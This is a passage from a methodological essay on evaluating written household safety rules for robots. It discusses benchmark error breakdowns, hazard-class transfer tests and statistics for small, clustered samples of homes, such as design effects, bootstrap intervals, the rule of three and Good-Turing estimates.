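*GuardianBench*, which tests general-purpose models without a written rule set, helps show what kind of repair each hazard class needs. The researchers collected 19,136 wrong answers from 16 models and used another model to check the reasoning in each one. It checked, in order, whether the reasoning mentioned the detail that mattered, whether it applied the right safety rule or mechanism, and whether the verdict followed from the reasoning. The first failed check determined the error type.

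| Hazard class | Errors | Missed cue | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 951 | 69.4% | 27.4% |
| Chemicals | 3,890 | 71.6% | 26.8% |
| Foreign objects | 353 | 75.6% | 22.9% |
| Microbiology | 3,426 | 76.5% | 22.8% |
| Reactivity | 967 | 75.8% | 22.0% |
| Combustibles | 1,954 | 74.5% | 20.6% |
| Substances | 1,125 | 76.3% | 20.4% |
| Temperature abuse | 564 | 79.6% | 19.3% |
| Storage | 1,795 | 78.6% | 19.2% |
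| Electricity | 387 | 77.3% | 18.6% |
| Thermal | 743 | 79.3% | 17.9% |
| Mechanics | 849 | 80.6% | 15.8% |
| Instability | 560 | 83.9% | 15.5% |
| Obstruction | 1,572 | 81.9% | 15.3% |

In most of the remaining errors, either the model stated the danger but approved the task anyway, or all three checks passed but the answer was wrong. For example, one model warned that changing the bulb in a plugged-in lamp could cause an electric shock, then labelled the task safe.

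Missed cues, such as the sun on the snack platter, are the most common error in every class. Wrong rules account for 22% to 28% of errors in the four classes that the researchers group under contamination and health, the top four in the table. When errors are pooled, the share is about 25% for those four classes and 19% for the other ten. The two groups aren't sharply separated, though, because the share for reactivity is almost the same as for microbiology.

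False alarms, in which a model wrongly rejects a safe task, probably explain only a small part of the gap. The class figures combine false alarms with missed hazards, and 33.5% of false alarms involved a wrong rule, compared with 19.3% of missed hazards. However, false alarms are only about a sixth of all errors, and they would account for about 5 of the 6 points only if every one of them fell in the contamination and health classes.

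The wrong-rule figures probably also understate the need for better rules. If a model misses the cue but would have applied the wrong rule even if it had noticed it, the error counts only as a missed cue. Improving the robot's cameras could therefore turn some missed cues into wrong-rule errors.

These figures show how the errors in each class divide up, but not how likely an error is. Chemicals have ten times as many errors as electricity, but the benchmark may also contain many more questions about chemicals. The breakdown suggests that written rules could help most with contamination and health hazards, where models more often see the relevant detail but still reason badly. It doesn't compare familiar with unfamiliar homes, so it doesn't show whether such rules would keep working in a new home.

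### Leaving one class out

A direct test of transfer between classes would remove one class from everything the rule author sees:

1. Sort the hazards into classes before anyone writes rules. A hazard with two mechanisms, such as bleach near a hot stove, belongs to both classes and is removed whenever either one is left out.
2. Give one author material that includes every class, and another author the same amount of material without, say, contamination.
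3. Score both rule sets on the same contamination hazards in the same held-out homes.
4. Repeat with each of the other classes, using several authors so that one person's skill doesn't decide the result.

These invented results show how the test separates transfer from difficulty.

| Class | Coverage, author saw the class | Coverage, class left out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
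| Contamination | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Crushing | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Rules about other hazards rarely cover contamination, so its coverage depends heavily on rules written specifically for it. Coverage of crushing is low even when the person writing the rules has seen examples, so crushing is hard to write rules for, and leaving it out of the examples explains little of the low coverage. An evaluator who looked only at the 25% in the last row might wrongly conclude that rules transfer badly to crushing.

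No published study appears to have run this test on written household rules. The experiment in *SAFEMIND* comes close, but each of its single-source collections leaves out two kinds of risk instead of one. Adding three collections, each combining two kinds and leaving out the third, would allow a proper test with the same tasks and software. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on left-out types of scene, but they used a guard model, so their results don't show how a written rule would perform.

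As with held-out safety principles, some of the remaining coverage would come from the author's general knowledge, such as that raw meat can make people ill, and some from broad rules about other things. Evaluators can tell which by reading the rule that matched each hazard. A rule about washing chopping boards came from general knowledge, but a rule about keeping unsafe substances off food might have come from examples of spilled detergent.

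Changing the objects while keeping the hazard is also useful. *LEASH* (2026) has 92 simulated robot tasks in 19 families. Each family starts from a base task, and the others keep its layout and hazard but replace one or more objects. An author could write rules from the 19 base tasks, and the evaluator could score them on the other 73 using correct descriptions. If coverage fell, the rules would probably be too closely tied to particular objects, since the layout and mechanism would be unchanged. That would be a loss within a class, the second sum in the formula.

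Tests of a left-out hazard class also need a way to record harm that nobody planned for, because a checklist from the same source as the rules could miss that class too. In *LEASH*, a person reviews every run and labels any harm that occurs, even if no rule for the task describes it.

### Classes too small to rank

Even a good test can't rank classes that have only a few hazards. The results of *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrate this problem, although the study involved neither written rules nor a guard model. *ICAT* tested whether video generators show the harm that an action would cause, using 909 test cases built from accident reports and safety guidance for homes, laboratories and factories. Some developers use these generators to simulate a robot's actions.

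The cases fall into seven classes, from 291 about heat and fire down to 27 about lasers and radiation. An outcome score of 1 means the video showed the right harm at the right severity. The laser and radiation class ranked second of the seven for Google's Veo 3.1, with an average of 0.348, and fourth for OpenAI's Sora 2, with 0.133. With 27 cases, one video can move the average by 0.037. For Sora 2, one more success would have moved the class up to third, and one fewer would have moved it down to last.

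Lai and colleagues warn against ranking the classes by difficulty. When they counted only videos that showed the starting scene and the risky action correctly, Veo 3.1's averages ranged from 0.38 for electrical hazards to 0.61 for bursting or leaking pressure. The uncertainty intervals were between 0.09 and 0.35 wide, so the widest was larger than the 0.23 gap between the best and worst classes.

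Coverage estimates are less precise for hazard classes with fewer cases. If a rule set covers 18 of 27 hazards in a class, its coverage is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 81%. If it covers 194 of 291, the percentage is the same, but the interval is about 61% to 72%. The real uncertainty may be greater because cases can share a source. The 909 cases come from 350 summaries of accidents or safety advice, an average of 2.6 cases each, so the 27 laser and radiation cases may come from only about ten summaries.

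The number of cases in a class is also a poor guide to how common the hazard is, so the shares *p* and *q* have to come from inspecting the homes. Lai and colleagues note that their class sizes reflect their sources and how they built the benchmark. They included only hazards with visible consequences, and none of their seven classes covers food contamination. An evaluator who took *p* and *q* from a benchmark like this would give contamination a share of zero and might conclude that weak food rules didn't matter.

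A rare class barely affects overall coverage. If a class makes up 3% of hazards, as lasers and radiation do here, a 50-point fall in its coverage lowers the overall figure by 1.5 points. For a rare but deadly hazard, such as a gas leak, the evaluator should publish the number of cases covered next to the number tested, and collect more cases before comparing it with other classes.

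## What a small sample of homes can show

A test with 300 hazards from 20 homes still samples only 20 kitchens and 20 families' habits. Hazards in the same home often have a common cause. For example, if no rule applies to a warming tray, the rule set may miss the napkins on it, the plastic spoon leaning against it and the jug of water beside its plug. The evaluator then counts three misses that all involve the same appliance.

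Surveys of real homes show some of these shared causes. In *Characteristics and predictors of home injury hazards among toddlers in Wenzhou, China*, which covered 366 toddlers, hazards correlated with the type of house (0.23), the parents' education (−0.22) and how well the family functioned (−0.19). Each of these affects a whole household, so it can affect many hazards at once. The survey didn't test whether any rules covered the hazards, but a rule author who has never seen a certain type of house will probably miss several of its hazards together.

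The evaluator should therefore sample homes rather than individual hazards, by choosing homes at random from those where the robot will work and listing the hazards in each one. The evaluator should also report both the number of homes and the number of hazards.

### How much information 300 hazards carry

Statisticians measure the cost of sampling in groups with the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

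`design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r`

Here *m* is the number of hazards per home and *r* is the within-home correlation. If *r* is 0, knowing that the rules cover one hazard in a home doesn't help predict whether they cover another. If *r* is 1, the rules cover either every hazard or none in each home.

With 20 homes, 15 hazards in each and *r* = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8. Dividing 300 by 3.8 gives 79, so the 300 hazards carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. At 80% coverage, the 95% margin of error for 300 independent hazards is

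`1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) = 4.5 points`

Replacing 300 with 79 gives 8.8 points, or nearly twice as much. The result depends heavily on *r*.

| Within-home correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent hazards | 95% margin at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 4.5 points |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 176 | 5.9 points |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 79 | 8.8 points |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 38 | 12.8 points |
| 1 | 15.0 | 20 | 17.5 points |

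No published study appears to have measured *r* for household safety rules. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most within-group correlations between 0 and 0.2, but correlations in tests of AI systems can be higher. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined three language-model tests with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. Allowing for the groups made the standard errors 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large. If the groups within each test were equal in size, those ratios would correspond to *r* of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. An evaluator should estimate *r* from the test homes instead of assuming a value.

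Finding more hazards in the same homes helps little. Swenor, Yonge and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Home Environment Assessment for the Visually Impaired (HEAVI)*, had three people inspect 20 American homes for fall hazards, and each inspector found between 33 and 36 per home on average. If an evaluator of safety rules also listed 34 hazards in each of 20 homes, then with *r* = 0.2 those 680 hazards would be worth only 89 independent ones, up from 79 with 15 hazards per home. Listing 15 hazards in each of 40 homes would produce fewer hazards, 600, but they would be worth 158 independent ones. Hazards from 20 homes can never be worth more than 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 independent ones, however many the evaluator lists.

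The same limit applies to Yao and colleagues' test of a trained model on 3,000 hazards in four rooms of one unseen home. The test shows how well the model did in that home, but with *r* = 0.2, the 3,000 hazards would provide only about as much evidence about homes in general as five independent hazards.

### Resampling whole homes

The design effect is useful for planning a test. Once the results are in, the evaluator can calculate an interval without assuming a value for *r*, by using the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data. The important step is to draw whole homes:

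1. List the 20 homes, with the number of hazards in each and the number that the rules matched.
2. Draw a home at random, record it and put it back in the list. Repeat until there are 20 draws. Some homes will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate coverage for the drawn homes, counting a home twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

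*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, describes this method as suitable for many kinds of statistical models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrased questions the same way, resampling each question with all its paraphrases.

In the earlier invented example of a large house, a flat and a studio, pooled coverage was 75%. Treating the 80 hazards as independent gives a margin of error of 9.5 points. Resampling whole homes gives a much wider 95% interval, from 20% to 90%. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three homes from these three with replacement. One is the studio three times, with 20% coverage, and another is the large house three times, with 90%. Each has a 3.7% chance, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end.

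Even that interval could be too narrow, since resampling can't produce a home worse than the studio. With one test home, every draw gives the same score, so the interval has no width even though the evaluator is still uncertain.

Statisticians disagree about what to do with small samples. Miller recommends a formula that adjusts the standard error for groups, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the calculation is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that such formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores, and found that both the standard formulas and the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true score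 only 92.5% of the time.

Only one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried for grouped questions was reliable at every sample size. It is a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall average. In a household test, each home would be a group with its own coverage, and the model would estimate the average coverage and the variation between homes together. Bowyer and colleagues generated their simulated data from the same model, which gives the method an advantage. But when they changed the assumptions behind the data, it generally still did at least as well as the standard formulas.

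With 20 homes, the warning from Bowyer and colleagues is more relevant than Miller's formula. An evaluator could reasonably report both the Bayesian interval and the resampled one, and publish the counts for each home so that others can check them. If the author has already used the test homes to revise the rules, neither interval corrects for that.

### Comparing two rule sets on the same homes

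Two rule sets can each have a margin of nearly 9 points and still differ clearly. A home full of unusual appliances lowers both scores, so the evaluator should subtract one score from the other within each home. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of the difference:

`SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × c × SE_A × SE_B)`

Here *c* is the correlation between the two rule sets' scores across homes. Suppose rule set A covers 82% of hazards and rule set B covers 75%, each with a standard error of 4.5 points. If an evaluator tested them in separate groups of homes, *c* would be 0 and the margin on the 7-point difference would be 12.5 points, so B could easily be the better set. If the evaluator tested both in the same homes and *c* were 0.8, the margin would be 5.6 points, and A would be clearly better.

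To get the interval by resampling, the evaluator draws homes as before and keeps each home's two scores together. If B is A plus some extra rules, its coverage can't be lower than A's, so the comparison is useful for measuring how much coverage the extra rules add and how many false alarms they add.

This pairing does not help in measuring the coverage drop, because the rule-writing homes and held-out homes are different homes. With 20 of each and the same assumptions as before, the margin on the drop is about 12.5 points, so a measured drop of 10 points would be consistent with no drop. If the evaluator wants only the drop from those particular rule-writing homes and has scored every hazard in them, coverage there has no sampling error, and the margin falls to about 9 points.

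### When every home passes

Suppose an evaluator checks 20 homes and finds no uncovered hazard in any of them. That doesn't mean other homes have none. If a share *p* of all homes contain an uncovered hazard, the chance that *n* randomly chosen homes all lack one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which that chance is only 5%:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n`

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30, but it is only slightly too cautious for a sample of 20.

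| Homes checked, none with an uncovered hazard | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Even if the rules cover every hazard in 20 sampled homes, up to about one home in seven could still contain an uncovered hazard. Entering 300 hazards into the formula instead of 20 homes would give 1%, but that would be the wrong figure for homes, and the calculation would also require hazards in the same home to be independent.

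The rule requires independent observations, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*. For household tests, this means the evaluator has to choose the homes at random from the population in question. Twenty flats that one landlord fitted with the same cookers would not qualify. The evaluator also has to keep the safety rules fixed throughout, and the inspectors have to notice every uncovered hazard.

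It is difficult for inspectors to recognise every home that has an uncovered hazard. In the study by Swenor and colleagues, an occupational therapist and two people without that training assessed 73 items, and the researchers dropped 28 of them, mostly because the inspectors did not agree well enough. For one dropped item, loose electrical or phone cords on the floor, agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Suppose inspectors find no uncovered hazard in 20 homes. If they would recognise only 60% of the homes that have one, the upper bound on the share of such homes rises from 15% to 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25%.

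A perfect result is also unlikely for a whole rule set. If the rules cover 80% of hazards and a typical home has 15, most homes will probably have at least one uncovered hazard. The rule of three is more useful for a narrow question, such as whether any home has a gas hazard that the rules miss. If one of the 20 homes has such a hazard, the rule no longer applies, and the exact upper bound is about 22%.

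*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against comparing an upper limit for one option with an ordinary estimate for another. Suppose one rule set has no failures in 20 homes and another has failures in 3 of 60. The first set's failure rate has a cautious upper limit of 15%, while the second set's observed rate is 5%, so comparing these figures would make the first set look worse even though it had no failures. The evaluator should compare either both upper limits or both estimates.

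### Hazard types nobody has seen yet

An evaluator may also want to know how many kinds of hazard the sample has missed. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, answered the equivalent question for animals, and credited the central formula to Alan Turing. If a random sample contains *N* animals, and *n₁* species appear in it exactly once, then

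`chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ n₁ / N`

Suppose the 300 hazards in the test include 24 types that appear only once. The chance that the next hazard is of a new type is about 24 ÷ 300 = 8%, so the types already seen account for about 92% of all hazards.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. If we remove one hazard from the sample, its type is missing from the other 299 only if that type appeared once. Removing each hazard in turn and treating it as the next one found gives 24 "new" types in 300 attempts.

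The estimate depends on how broadly the evaluator defines a type of hazard. If "something flammable on something hot" is one type, the napkins on the warming tray may not count as a new one. If every combination of objects is its own type, almost every hazard appears only once and the estimate approaches 100%. The evaluator should settle the definitions before counting.

Software testers have used the formula. A fuzzer is a program that feeds many generated inputs to other software to find faults. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each route an input can take through the software as a species. If a fuzzer has found no faults, the estimated chance that the next input takes a new route serves as an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a fault. Böhme tested the method on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that the estimates became more accurate with more inputs.

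That upper limit doesn't apply to safety rules. A rule set can miss a hazard of a familiar type, and a general rule can cover a type that nobody has seen. The 8% is therefore the share of hazards the test gives no direct evidence about, and the rules may cover some of them.

Sampling by home breaks the formula's assumption of a random sample. A family that keeps kerosene in drinks bottles may have three of them. That type of hazard then appears three times in the data and doesn't count as rare, even though only one family in the sample does this, so the estimate comes out too low.

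Pananjady and colleagues show how large the error can be when neighbouring observations resemble each other. In one of their examples, there are far more types than observations, and each observation usually repeats the one before it. If it does so 95% of the time, the formula estimates the unseen share of the population at 5% or less on average, although the true share is more than 75%. Their solution is to leave out a whole stretch of neighbouring observations at a time. The equivalent here is to leave out a whole home and check which of its hazard types appear in the other 19.

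Suppose that, in addition to the 24 types that appear once, 16 types appear several times but only in one home each, and that these 16 account for 36 hazards. Then 40 types each appear in only one home, and together they account for 60 hazards. Suppose also that these 40 types come from 14 of the 20 homes.

| Quantity to estimate | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next hazard is of a new type, ignoring homes | 24 ÷ 300 | 8% |
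| Share of the next home's hazards that are of new types | 60 ÷ 300 | 20% |
| Number of new types in the next home | 40 ÷ 20 | 2 |
| Chance that the next home has any new type | 14 ÷ 20 | 70% |

Counting by home raises the estimated share of new hazards from 8% to 20%. It also gives households a figure they can use, which is about a 70% chance that the next home contains a type of hazard the evaluator never saw. Software testers group their data similarly. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025), each unit contains all the inputs from a fixed period, and a part of the program counts as rare if inputs from only one unit reached it.

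The last two rows of the table can differ greatly when one home is very unusual. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the 100th run of a program reaches a section that no earlier run had. The number of items seen in only one run rises from 4 to 1,021, so the expected number of new items in the next run rises from 0.04 to 10.21. The share of runs with such an item rises only from 2% to 3%. In tests on eight real programs, the method based on the share of runs estimated the chance of finding anything new with a median error one-fifth as large as the usual formula's. A home with a pottery kiln in the garage could distort a household test in the same way, so the evaluator should report both figures.

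### Reweighting and its limit

A random sample of homes can still differ from the homes where a company plans to sell its robot. Suppose 15 of the 20 test homes have electric hobs, with 84% coverage, and five have gas hobs, with 68%. The average is 80%. If only 40% of the target homes have electric hobs and 60% have gas, the evaluator can reweight the results:

`0.4 × 84% + 0.6 × 68% = 74.4%`

This resembles the earlier hazard-mix formula, but it reweights homes instead of hazards. Each gas home now counts 4.5 times as much as each electric one. The result is less precise because it depends mostly on the five gas homes. By the usual formula for unequal weights, the 20 homes give about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones.

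Reweighting works only if homes with the same kind of hob are otherwise similar enough in the sample and the target population. The Wenzhou survey suggests that matching homes on a single characteristic won't ensure this. House type had one of the strongest correlations with home hazards, but at 0.23 it explained only about 5% of the variation.

Some kinds of home may be missing from the sample. Swenor and colleagues recruited people around Baltimore and Washington who were easy to reach and had an average of 15.6 years of education. In rural West Bengal, *Community Based Assessment of Unintentional Injuries in a Community Development Block* counted movable burning stoves, called chulas, and pressure stoves on the floor among the signs of an unsafe cooking area. If a sample contains no home with a chula, weighting the results cannot make up for the gap, because there are no results from such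 homes to weight.

The evaluator can still calculate how much the missing homes could change overall coverage. Suppose 10% of the target homes cook on chulas, and the other 90% have the same mix of electric and gas as before. If the rules cover none of the hazards in the chula homes, overall coverage is 0.9 × 74.4% = 67%. If they cover all of them, it is 77%. Those 10 points of uncertainty are in addition to the sampling error, and testing more electric and gas homes would not reduce them.

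Böhme describes the same limit in software testing, where estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. He compares the fuzzer to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. The limit also applies to the rule of three and to estimates of unseen hazard types. A sample of flats with electric hobs might suggest that new types of hazard are rare in flats of that kind, but it isn't evidence about other homes.

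### The average home and the worst home

All the margins given so far for coverage concern an average, and a family may live in a home that is far from average. The within-home correlation also shows how much homes differ. With 80% average coverage and *r* = 0.2, the standard deviation of coverage between homes is

`√(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18, or 18 points`

If coverage varies between homes as in the model Bowyer and colleagues used, the rules would cover less than half the hazards in about 8% of homes. A random sample of 20 homes would have about a 19% chance of including none of those homes. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error on the 80% average but would not make those homes safer.

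The lowest score in the sample can also make a home look worse than it is. Suppose the rules' true coverage is 80% in every home. With 15 hazards per home, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 20 homes will score 60% or lower by luck. Before concluding that the lowest-scoring home is unusual, the evaluator should look for more hazards there and read the ones the rules missed.

A random sample supports a limited claim about bad homes, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. After scoring 20 homes, an evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of homes would score below the lowest one in the sample. Lowering that to 5% takes 59 homes, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. No sample can show how low the worst home would score. To learn about that, the evaluator has to seek out difficult homes, such as one with a charcoal stove, a one-year-old and cords across the floor.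 The evaluator then has to report those results separately from the average.
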